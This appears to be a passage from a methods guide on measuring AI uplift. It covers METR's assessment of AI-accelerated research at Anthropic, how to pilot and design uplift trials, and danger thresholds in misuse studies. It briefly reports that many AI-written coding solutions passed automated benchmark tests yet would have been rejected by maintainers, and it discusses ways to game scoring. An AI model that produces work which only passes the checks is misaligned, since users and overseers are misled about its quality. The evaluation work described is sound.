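Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise in code per person. It was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. He judges informally that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones they replaced, so wordiness would explain more of the early increase than of the later one. A weakness of this argument is that researchers who produce code this fast may stop reading it, and then nobody would notice if it became bloated.

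The other problem is code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Suppose that five of every eight lines are like this and worth a tenth as much as ordinary code. Effective code output then rises 3.5-fold instead of 8-fold, and uplift falls to 1.9. The model already accounts for some of this, since extra code is worth less and less when *σ* is low. But it also assumes that researchers spend their time where it does the most good, and they may write more code simply because it has become fun.

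Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, and it gave an uplift of 2.33–2.66. Adding the 1.83 adjustment for length lowered the range to 1.84–2.08, so his conclusion that uplift is above 2 depends on the code not being much longer than before. He presents the assumptions and the conclusion as his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

In a reply to Kwa, one reader reports that their team now tests product ideas faster than before but finds good ones about as often. A count of merged code would include the extra tests as extra output.

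### Code that passes its tests

Counting only merged code should filter out the worst code, and a merge is better evidence of quality than passing automatic tests. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions they reviewed, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. That estimate adjusts for the maintainers also rejecting some human work. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their code after review, as a human contributor would, so current agents given a reviewer's comments might do much better.

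Passing automatic tests is therefore a poor substitute for acceptance by someone who has to maintain the code. But how informative a merge is depends on how carefully reviewers checked the code. If a company's reviewers start approving AI-written code with less scrutiny, its merge count will rise even if the work is no more useful. Recording how much merged code remains unchanged after three months, or how often someone has to revert it, would help detect this.

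### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included self-reports, output counts and a measure of results. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they reported getting an average of about 12 times as much work done with the most capable internal model as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

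METR compared this with a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Slack polls, October 2026 | about 12× | People's own work now with what they imagine doing without AI |
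| Merged code, second quarter of 2026 | 8× | Code per contributor now with 2021–2024 |
| Kwa's basic model | 2.83× | The value of one person's research with and without coding agents |
| Capability index | 1.9× | The models' rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate before |

The first and last rows differ so much partly because they measure different things. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that an experiment someone sets up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments can all produce nothing useful. So a person can do far more tasks while the company's models improve only a little faster.

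Waiting for computers doesn't explain the whole difference. Under the rule of thumb with an exponent of 0.55, staff who were truly 12 times as productive would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, well above the top of the index's interval. By the same rule, a pace of 1.9 would require researchers to be only about 3.2 times as productive. The poll answers are probably much too high as a measure of value, even if staff honestly reported how fast particular tasks now go. If the average was an arithmetic mean, a few very high answers could also have raised it a lot. For example, nine answers of 3 and one of 100 average 12.7.

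METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7, which corresponds to researchers being about 2.7 times as productive, close to Kwa's 2.83. The match is mildly encouraging because one figure comes from lines of code and the other from test scores. But it depends on a rough exponent and METR's subjective 80 percent, and the two figures cover different periods.

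### What the index leaves out

The index measures how quickly the models improve, whatever the cause. It has no control group, so it can't show how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

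The benchmarks in the index are well-specified tasks with easily checked results. They provide little information about work such as deciding which experiment to run, and the models are nearing full marks on more and more of them. METR notes that progress on checkable tasks may overstate general progress, but that the index has also sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models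 to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The range from 1.3 to 3 summarizes the evidence better than the confidence interval does.

Choosing a baseline is like choosing a control condition. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic may have been moving unusually slowly. If its normal pace was a quarter faster, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to research. The policy's threshold is a doubling of that rate that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

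### What Anthropic withheld, and its reply

Anthropic redacted evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had also seen surveys by team, counts of code and pull requests for some research teams, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances, according to the METR summary quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Such data could test Kwa's assumptions about how useful the extra code is, but outsiders have only METR's overall judgment.

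Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's public account was too modest. In August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR, which had also read the private version of that report, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, according to Brinsa. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

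Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

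The redactions may well be justified on those grounds, but they prevent readers from testing the most important claim, that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic could have published some data, such as how its researchers now divide their time, without revealing its methods.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, the company had said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

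## Piloting the measures before the main study

A pilot is a small trial run of a study, done mainly to test the measures. Many faults show up as soon as a few people try the task, such as a pass mark that skilled staff can't reach or a time limit that cuts off half of the control arm. Researchers who find such a fault during the main study must either keep a bad measure or change the rules partway through.

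The steps below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so that a team can fix the task before paying many people to attempt it. The cut-offs are rules of thumb.

| Step | What it detects | Result that should stop or change the study |
|---|---|---|
| Experts review the task and staff attempt it | A task unlike the real job; an impossible pass mark | Experts wouldn't trust someone who passed, or competent staff fail |
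| Three to five people think aloud | Misread instructions, missing information | Two people misunderstand the same thing |
| About ten people per arm do the whole study | Bad time limits, faulty equipment, dropouts | One arm quits or runs out of time much more often |
| Floor and ceiling checks | A task too hard or too easy to show a difference | Fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent pass in either arm |
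| Two graders score the same work | A vague marking scheme | Agreement is little better than chance |
| A search for shortcuts | Ways to score well without the skill | Someone without the skill passes |
| Checks of time logs and control-arm leakage | Wrong times; control participants using AI | Logs are off by as much as the expected effect, or chatbots are easy to reach |
| A rehearsal of the analysis | A test that fails on realistic data; too few people | No plausible result would change the decision |

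### Reviewing and rewriting the task

For the housing office, expert review means showing the invented claim to a few experienced caseworkers and asking whether they would let someone who decided it correctly handle real claims alone. Staff should then attempt the task with the same tools and time limit as the participants.

A run-through like this would probably have caught two problems in Active Site's laboratory trial. Before anyone handed in a sample, Hong and colleagues cut the cloning task's DNA requirement to a fifth of the original amount, to match the capacity of the kit they had supplied. After the work had ended, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth as well. The run-through should also confirm that bad work fails. Biolo and colleagues checked that correct security repairs passed their hidden tests and that the original flawed code failed them.

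Next, a few people attempt the task while saying what they are thinking. If a trainee says "I suppose I'm not allowed to phone the employer", the instructions have a gap that a pass rate would not reveal. The designer should ignore these people's scores and times, because talking slows people down and can change how they work.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes this kind of revision in unusual detail. The study tested whether programmers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. The researchers wrote five tasks based on a little-known Python library (a package of ready-made code), tested them in several pilots, and kept two. The quiz that participants took after the tasks, without AI, went through five versions. The researchers checked that each question correlated with the overall score, that its average score was reasonable, and that no question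 gave away the answer to another. They left out questions that required writing code, because small syntax errors would have lowered scores without showing a lack of understanding.

### Running both arms at small scale

Once the task makes sense, about ten people per arm should go through the entire study. The eight doctoral students in Biolo and colleagues' pilot had 20 minutes for each repair. Half of the attempts without AI took 18 minutes or longer, and participants said that 20 minutes was often too short without help. Such a short limit makes AI's effect on speed look smaller, because someone who would have needed 40 minutes without AI is recorded as taking 20. The researchers raised the limit to 30 minutes.

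The pilot offered only GPT-4o mini, while the main study will also offer newer models, so the pilot was a better test of the time limit for people without AI than for people with it.

A pilot with ten people per arm is too small to measure uplift reliably. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, the pilot's estimate could easily fall anywhere from −0.4 to 1.4. A team that got 1.0 by luck and planned the main study around it would recruit about 16 people per arm when it needed 64. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest effect that would change the decision the study is meant to inform.

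### Checking for floor and ceiling effects

If AI doubles the odds of passing, the number of people a trial needs to detect this depends on the share of people who pass without AI. The table is based on an 80 percent chance of detection at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

| Pass without AI | Pass with AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 510 |
| 20% | 33% | about 170 |
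| 50% | 67% | about 135 |
| 80% | 89% | about 255 |
| 95% | 97% | about 960 |

According to Active Site, its single tasks showed differences better than the full sequence did because their pass rates were nearer 50 percent.

A pilot with ten people can distinguish a task with a 50 percent success rate from one with a 5 percent rate, because at 50 percent all ten would fail in only about one pilot in a thousand. Ten people are too few to distinguish 5 percent from 15 percent. Difficulty ratings add a little information. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment whose task had to be neither too easy nor too hard for people with different levels of education. In the control group, less-educated participants rated the task harder than more-educated ones did, but very few called it very difficult. Ratings can't replace scores, though, because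 people may find a task easy and still get it wrong.

### Grader agreement

Suppose two assessors at the housing office independently judge whether 40 letters to applicants are acceptable. Both accept 24 and both reject 6. One assessor also accepts 6 that the other rejects, and the other accepts 4 that the first rejects. They agree on 75 percent of the letters, but they would often agree by luck. One accepts 75 percent of the letters and the other 70 percent, so if they judged at random they would still agree 60 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

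kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Many researchers want at least 0.6, so the office should rewrite its marking scheme.

Plain agreement is especially misleading when almost no plans pass. If two graders each pass one plan out of 40 and they choose different plans, they agree on 95 percent of the plans but not on which one should pass. Kappa is then slightly below zero.

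In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) treat disagreement between graders as a sign that something needs fixing, such as an ambiguous concept or an underspecified procedure. They also warn against relying on agreement between AI graders, because models built in similar ways from overlapping data can make the same mistakes. A better check is a validation sample, in which people score some of the same work using a clear rubric. In an uplift study, that sample should include work from both arms, because an AI grader might favor text that an AI wrote.

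### What a noisy measure costs

Grading is only one source of noise. A trainee may have a bad day, or the invented claim may involve a rule the trainee read that morning. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.49, about half of the variation is noise.

Random noise doesn't change the average difference between the arms, but it spreads the scores out, so the difference looks smaller relative to the spread:

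observed effect = true effect × √reliability

The square root of 0.49 is 0.7, so a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations appears as 0.35. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs about

*n* = 16 ÷ *d*²

people per arm. That is 64 people for an effect of 0.5 and 131 for an effect of 0.35, so the noisy measure doubles the size of the study.

The office could instead give each trainee two claims and average the scores. If the errors on the two claims are independent, reliability rises from *r* to 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), here from 0.49 to 0.66, and the trial needs about 97 trainees per arm. Giving each trainee a second claim may well be cheaper than recruiting 34 more trainees per arm. A second grader would help only if the noise came from the grading.

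Errors in right-or-wrong marks also shrink the measured difference between arms. Suppose assessors wrongly fail a fifth of the good decisions and wrongly pass a tenth of the bad ones. True pass rates of 30 and 45 percent then appear as 31 and 41.5 percent, and the office needs about 325 trainees per arm instead of 160.

Shen and Tamkin's main study had only 52 participants, so it needed a quiz with little noise. People who had used AI scored 17 percent lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. A trial that size detects an effect that large about three times in four. If a noisier quiz had shrunk the standardized difference by 30 percent, the trial would have detected it less than half the time.

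Small pilots give only a rough idea of reliability. If 20 trainees each decide two claims and their scores on the two correlate at 0.49, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.77. A result near zero should still stop the study, but a good result doesn't prove that the measure is reliable.

### Shortcuts, time logs and leaks

Someone on the team should try to score well without the skill being measured, for example by pasting the whole task into a chatbot and handing in its first answer, or by submitting every option on a list. The second approach would probably have exposed the generous scoring of material requests in Active Site's cloning task.

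The designer then has to decide whether the shortcut matters. The AI assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study could write complete, correct code for both tasks, so finished code wasn't evidence of what a participant had learned. They allowed the shortcut and measured learning with the quiz. If the housing office expects its caseworkers to paste claims into the assistant at work, any gain from doing so in the trial is part of the uplift.

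To test time logging, a few participants can log their hours while software records their screens. The pilot should include cases such as waiting for the assistant or working on two claims at once, because people interpret the logging rules for these differently.

A staff member can test for leakage by trying to reach a chatbot from a control-arm computer. In Active Site's trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm later reported occasionally using AI to help them study, and excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions. But if a fifth of the housing office's control trainees secretly got the full benefit of the assistant, a 15-point gap would shrink to 12, and the trial would need about one and a half times as many people.

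Experts interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggest keeping the arms in separate places and offering an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing pay. The experts also note that bonuses encourage people to try as hard as they would in real life but give the control arm a reason to cheat. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a trial that required screen recordings to check for unauthorized help. A pilot can show how many people refuse to take part on such terms.

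### Rehearsing the analysis

Before the main study, the team should run its complete analysis on invented data, including data in which almost nobody passes. Hong and colleagues had to replace their planned statistical test because it is unreliable when there are few successes. A trial run with low pass rates would have revealed this before they registered the test.

Researchers can also rehearse an analysis on existing data, which exposes flaws at far less expense than a trial would. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes pilot analyses of public data that helped "chiefly by failing informatively". In one, students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the researchers couldn't attribute the gap to AI. The same analysis compared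 students who used AI in different ways, but the sample was too small to detect any plausible effect.

### Active Site's planning numbers

Pilot work doesn't guarantee a good plan. Hong and colleagues based their sample size on what they call pilot simulations, but the tasks were considerably harder for novices than those simulations and expert advice had suggested.

| Task | Planned, internet only | Observed, internet only | Planned, with AI | Observed, with AI |
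|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, the researchers needed about 75 people per arm, and they enrolled 76 and 77. A companion survey of experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower pass rates of 12.0 and 27.0 percent, which would have required about 115 people per arm by the same method. Even these predictions were too high. The internet arm's actual pass rate was 6.6 percent. At that rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the pass rate to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

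The planning figure for cell culture in the internet arm was nearly exact. Most of the planning error came from cloning and virus production. The largest expected gain from AI was in cloning, but the trial found no gain in the cloning pass rate.

A rehearsal might also have led the researchers to question how they combined the tasks. Multiplying the three planned rates for the internet arm gives 13 percent. They assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and success at virus production, which raises the result to 18.8 percent. But participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If the planned 42 percent for virus production is a share of all participants, the combined rate should be 24.6 percent. If it is a share of those who had already passed cell culture, the combined rate should be 13 percent. To simulate participants one at a time,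 the team would have had to decide which share it meant.

A larger pilot could have caught the overestimated pass rate for cloning. Suppose 20 unaided novices had attempted the task for as long as the trial participants did. Six or fewer would have passed about 95 percent of the time at the true pass rate of 18 percent, but only about 1 percent of the time at the planned rate of 58.5 percent. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, so 20 more people might have cost around $250,000. That is a lot, but less than the cost of a trial that was unlikely to detect a doubling of the odds.

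Finding the problem with the warm-up task would have taken much less effort. Participants originally had to keep their pipetting errors to 5 percent or less before starting the main tasks. On the second day, with few people passing, the researchers raised the limit to 10 percent, and they decided that anyone still failing on day 10 could move on anyway. Since the problem appeared within two days, a two-day pilot with ten novices would probably have revealed it.

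Even a good pilot could not have measured the combined pass rate well. If the true rate is 6.6 percent, a pilot of 20 people would have no passes about a quarter of the time, and about one time in ten it would have three, an observed rate of 15 percent. Estimating the rate to within three percentage points would take about 260 people, more than the trial enrolled. If no one passes in a pilot of 20, the true rate is probably below 14 percent, which is useful mainly for rejecting a plan that assumes a higher rate.

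Designers who expect rare successes should therefore pilot the individual tasks, plan for a combined rate well below the estimate, and consider a different main outcome. Active Site would have needed about 440 people per arm to have its planned 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials. A longer trial might help more, because it could raise the pass rate.

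### AI agents as pilot participants

An AI agent can attempt the housing office's claim 200 times overnight. If it finds the answer in a file the designers forgot to remove, or keeps stopping at the same ambiguous instruction, the office can fix the task before recruiting anyone. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended using agents as additional pilot participants. Paskov and colleagues think agents could cheaply expose fragile tasks, unintended routes to an answer and ways to game the scoring, especially in tasks with many steps.

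Agents are much less useful for predicting how well people will do. They don't get bored or lose confidence, and they may have far more knowledge than a trainee. Novices using AI often scored well below the same models working alone, so an agent's pass rate could make a task look easier than it is for people. An agent may also correctly follow an instruction that confuses every human reader.

Agents are even worse stand-ins for the control arm, because those participants are supposed to work without AI. Telling a model to act like an unaided novice produces only a rough estimate of how novices would perform. Active Site's planners already had rough estimates, but they needed to know how many unaided people could complete cloning and virus production in a real laboratory. Paskov and colleagues recommend using agent runs to help design studies, not as evidence about people.

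### Tasks that go out of date

A task can pass every check in the pilot and still fail later because the AI has improved. Suppose the housing office repeats its trial with four successive versions of the assistant. The control arm's pass rate stays at 30 percent, while the AI arm's rises from 45 to 80 to 97 to 99 percent. Researchers could barely distinguish the last two versions from these results, even if the newest is much better at difficult real claims.

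METR's time horizons, which rate AI models by the length of task they can complete half the time, show how quickly test tasks can become too easy for AI models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But *METR's February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged collection as already nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimated horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. When a model rarely fails, testers can't tell how much harder the tasks would have to be to make it fail.

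Harder tasks are expensive to build. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

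*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's results on a new set of harder tasks. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these leave models room to improve, but people have to judge the results, which brings back the problems of grader agreement and noise.

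At that pace, a model released six months after a pilot could handle tasks about three times as long as the pilot's model could. Designers should therefore repeat the ceiling check just before launch, with the newest model working alone, and keep some harder tasks in reserve. They should also keep the model version constant if they can. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing many more requests after an update that left its name unchanged. Running the same prompts during the pilot and every week of the study would reveal such a change.

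A task can still be useful when scores reach the ceiling. If a developer wants to know whether beginners can now do something dangerous with AI, a 97 percent pass rate is enough to show that they can do that task. To find out whether its next model adds to the danger, the developer needs a harder task.

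## Checking the proxy and stating what the result supports

A pilot can show that a task is clear and that graders agree, but not whether trainees who decide an invented claim correctly will also decide real ones correctly. To find out, researchers can measure the real outcome for some participants, compare several proxies, follow people for longer, use a staggered release, or ask experts beforehand what each result would mean.

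### Measuring the real outcome for some participants

The best check is to record the target outcome for a random sample of people from both arms. A pass on the proxy has to mean the same thing with AI as without it, so data from one arm are not enough. *Principles and Guidelines* also warns that a measure that works in one condition may not work in the other.

After the trial, the housing office could mark 20 real claims by each trainee who passed and compare the two arms. If trainees' accuracy on real claims has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the office would need about 36 passing trainees per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap. With pass rates of 45 and 30 percent, it would have to put about 80 people through the AI arm and 120 through the control arm. Marking the 1,440 claims at half an hour each would take 720 hours, or about $21,600 at $30 an hour.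 That may be more than the trial cost, but it is cheap if the office is about to buy licences for hundreds of people.

Misuse researchers can't check a proxy against a real attack. They can only check it against a harmless task that is closer to one, as Active Site's laboratory trial did for written biology tests. METR made a similar check of automated software tests by having project maintainers review AI-written code. AI systems wrote that code working alone, though, so the review can't show whether passing the tests means something different when a person uses AI.

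### Comparing proxies and following people for longer

A trial can record several proxies with little extra work. If they disagree, at least one of them is misleading. Hofman's *Note-taking is still king, but can AI help with context?* describes a trial that he and colleagues ran with more than 400 pupils at seven English secondary schools. Each pupil studied two short history passages, one with a language model alone and the other by taking notes, with or without the model. On a test three days later, pupils did better when they had taken notes than when they had used only the model, yet many had rated the model as more helpful than note-taking.

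The pupils may have misjudged how much they learned. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that a Stanford review of 52 trials and quasi-experiments also found that students can believe they are learning more with AI when they are not. But the pupils may instead have learned things the test didn't measure. Hofman points out that it covered only what was in the passages, while many pupils had asked the model about the historical background. A few questions on that background would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

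Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the proxies may share a flaw. If the assistant writes both the decision and the letter to the applicant, both can improve while the trainee learns nothing. Researchers should also choose their measures in advance. In the trial across 19 universities, instructors had to name their measures of learning, engagement and satisfaction before they knew which arm their course was in. This kept them from picking a favorable measure afterwards, but an average across courses combines different measures.

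Following people for longer shows whether a gain lasts. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which reanalyzes the Turkish school trial, notes that students took the unaided exam minutes after practicing, on problems that matched the practice ones. The exam could therefore show what they could do without AI that day, but not what they would remember. Hofman's pupils waited three days before their test, and the Maryland tutoring trial followed students for a semester.

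The main weakness of a long follow-up is that people leave. Suppose the housing office checks on its 80 trainees after six months and finds that 30 of the 40 in each arm remain. In the AI arm, 24 of the 30 (80 percent) handle real claims well, compared with 21 of the 30 (70 percent) in the control arm. If all the trainees missing from the AI arm would have done badly and all those missing from the control arm would have done well, the assistant's true effect would be −17.5 points. If the reverse were true, it would be +32.5. Control trainees may also start using a chatbot in the meantime, which would shrink the gap. The office can limit both problems by checking sooner and by asking everyone who leaves why they left.

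### Staggered releases and recorded predictions

Companies often give a new tool to one group of staff before another. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called such releases a cheap and underused source of evidence, because companies often can't give a tool to everyone at once anyway. Suppose the housing office gives the assistant to its northern team in January and its southern team in July. By June, the northern team's accuracy on real claims has risen 8 points, from 70 to 78 percent, and the southern team's has risen 3 points, from 68 to 71 percent. Subtracting the southern team's gain, which reflects whatever else changed, leaves an estimated effect of 5 points.

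This method measures the target outcome directly and involves the people whose performance matters. But it assumes that both teams would have improved equally without the assistant. That assumption probably fails if the manager gave the assistant to the keenest team first. The office should choose the order of release at random, and it would need many more than two teams to separate the assistant's effect from chance. The 19-university trial used a related design, with new courses entering in each of three terms. This let the researchers account for changes between terms, including students' growing use of AI outside the study. The method doesn't work for rare disasters, because a release would have to cause several before anyone could compare groups.

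Predictions take the fewest resources to collect. Before the trial, the office could ask ten experienced caseworkers how much they would expect accuracy on real claims to improve if the trial showed a 15-point gain. If their answers ranged from 0 to 15 points, the office would know that even a clear trial result would not settle how much accuracy on real claims would improve. Active Site's companion survey did something similar. Recording predictions also stops people from claiming afterwards that they expected the result all along. It doesn't validate the proxy, because experts can share a mistaken belief about it.

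### Reading null and positive results

What a result supports depends on how the proxy relates to the real outcome. The table assumes a sound trial with enough participants.

| The proxy or the study | If AI makes no difference | If AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a step that nobody can skip | Evidence against uplift, strongest at the hardest step | Not enough to establish uplift, because people may fail at other steps |
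| Tests one route of several | Weak evidence about the other routes | Uplift on that route, but less overall if another route is easier |
| Has users with little AI practice | May understate what they could do later | Probably an underestimate of later uplift, unless the control arm's tools improve too |
| Records output that AI can produce alone | A reason to check whether people used the AI | Weak evidence that people became more skilled |
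| Uses a model that developers have since replaced | Weak evidence about current models | Current uplift may be larger |

A null result at one step doesn't rule out uplift overall, even if nobody can skip that step. In the earlier four-step attack, the steps had success chances of 50, 80, 10 and 50 percent, or 2 percent overall. If AI made no difference at the 10 percent step, it could still raise the overall chance to as much as 10 percent, a fivefold uplift, by making every other step certain. If the null result were at the 80 percent step instead, the limit would be 80 percent.

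A null result is also useful only if the trial was precise enough. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand what size of effect is too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Active Site's main result fails this check for any reasonable threshold, because its confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the success rate. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, the hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 36 points out of 100 but changed exam scores by −0.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −3 to +2. A school that had decided to ignore differences of less than 5 points could conclude that the tutor made no important difference to that exam.

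### When a rise and a danger threshold give different answers

The average score can rise without anyone becoming dangerous, and a small rise can matter a great deal if people were already close to success. The framework that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 is therefore used to test whether plans made with AI are materially better than plans made with a search engine, and whether the AI-assisted plans reach fixed levels that the researchers consider dangerous.

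The fixed levels require at least 10 percent of the assisted plans to show expert-level instruction by the model, and more than 70 percent to involve interactive technical instruction. Experts' average estimates of the plans' chances of success must also reach thresholds based on real plots. For example, 214 of 387 recorded chemical plots ended with someone using the agent, so the threshold for that outcome is 55 percent. Only 11 caused 100 or more casualties, so the threshold for mass casualties is 3 percent. Under the framework, the result counts as uplift only if the plans meet every condition.

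In the actual trial, chemical plans had an average estimated 11 percent chance of causing mass casualties, well above the 3 percent threshold, but the model had not materially improved them.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. It uses the framework's thresholds for use of a chemical agent and for mass casualties from a biological agent. Under the framework, a rise in probability must be at least 10 percentage points to be material.

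| Case | Without AI | With AI | Threshold | Material rise? | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 55% | Yes | No |
| B | 1% | 9% | 4% | No | Yes |
| C | 6% | 7% | 4% | No | Yes, but also without AI |

In case A, AI helps a lot, but the success rate stays below the threshold. In case C, the danger exists whether or not anyone releases the model. Case B should worry a developer most, because AI makes success nine times as likely and raises the success rate past the threshold. Yet the rise in case B is only 8 points, which doesn't count as material. Another measure, such as the accuracy of one part of the plan, could still show a material rise, but designers would do better to set a smaller minimum rise wherever the danger threshold is low.

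An average can also be low when a few plans are likely to succeed. Suppose 48 of 50 assisted plans have a 1 percent chance of success and the other two have a 60 percent chance. The average is 3.4 percent, below a 4 percent threshold, though two people have plans that would probably work. Researchers should report the share of plans above the threshold as well as the average.

The historical thresholds are also uncertain. The 7 percent radiological threshold for using a weapon comes from 3 plots out of 42, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 19.5 percent. The assisted plans averaged 23 percent, which is above that whole range. No recorded biological plot caused 100 casualties, so the researchers counted the four that caused at least 10 and set the threshold at 4 percent. For radiological plots, they counted a single attack with 50 casualties and got 2 percent. With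 a 2 percent threshold for biology, the assisted plans, at 2.6 percent, would have been above the threshold instead of below it.

Experts' guesses may not be on the same scale as historical rates. The technical experts gave chemical plans an average 11 percent chance of releasing the agent and the same chance of causing mass casualties, as if nearly every release would cause them. In the historical record, about one release in 20 did. Part of the difference may be that many past plotters did not aim for mass casualties, whereas the trial's scenario required it.

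### Righetti's lessons from the biology trial

In his February 2026 post for METR, Luca Righetti drew lessons for AI policy from Active Site's trial. He mainly proposes running in-depth trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks, the quicker tests that developers can repeat on each new model. Developers have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running.

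The proposal would help show how much real uplift a given benchmark score implies. But two trials a year would give only four comparisons after two years, and the relationship might change as chatbots give way to agents. Testing several models in each trial would give more comparisons. Righetti notes that adding a model is easy once researchers have recruited participants, because most of the cost is fixed. That is true if participants get one more model to choose from, but measuring each model's effect separately requires a separate arm for each model, and therefore more participants.

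Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so the trial of an open-weight model would have to come before its release.

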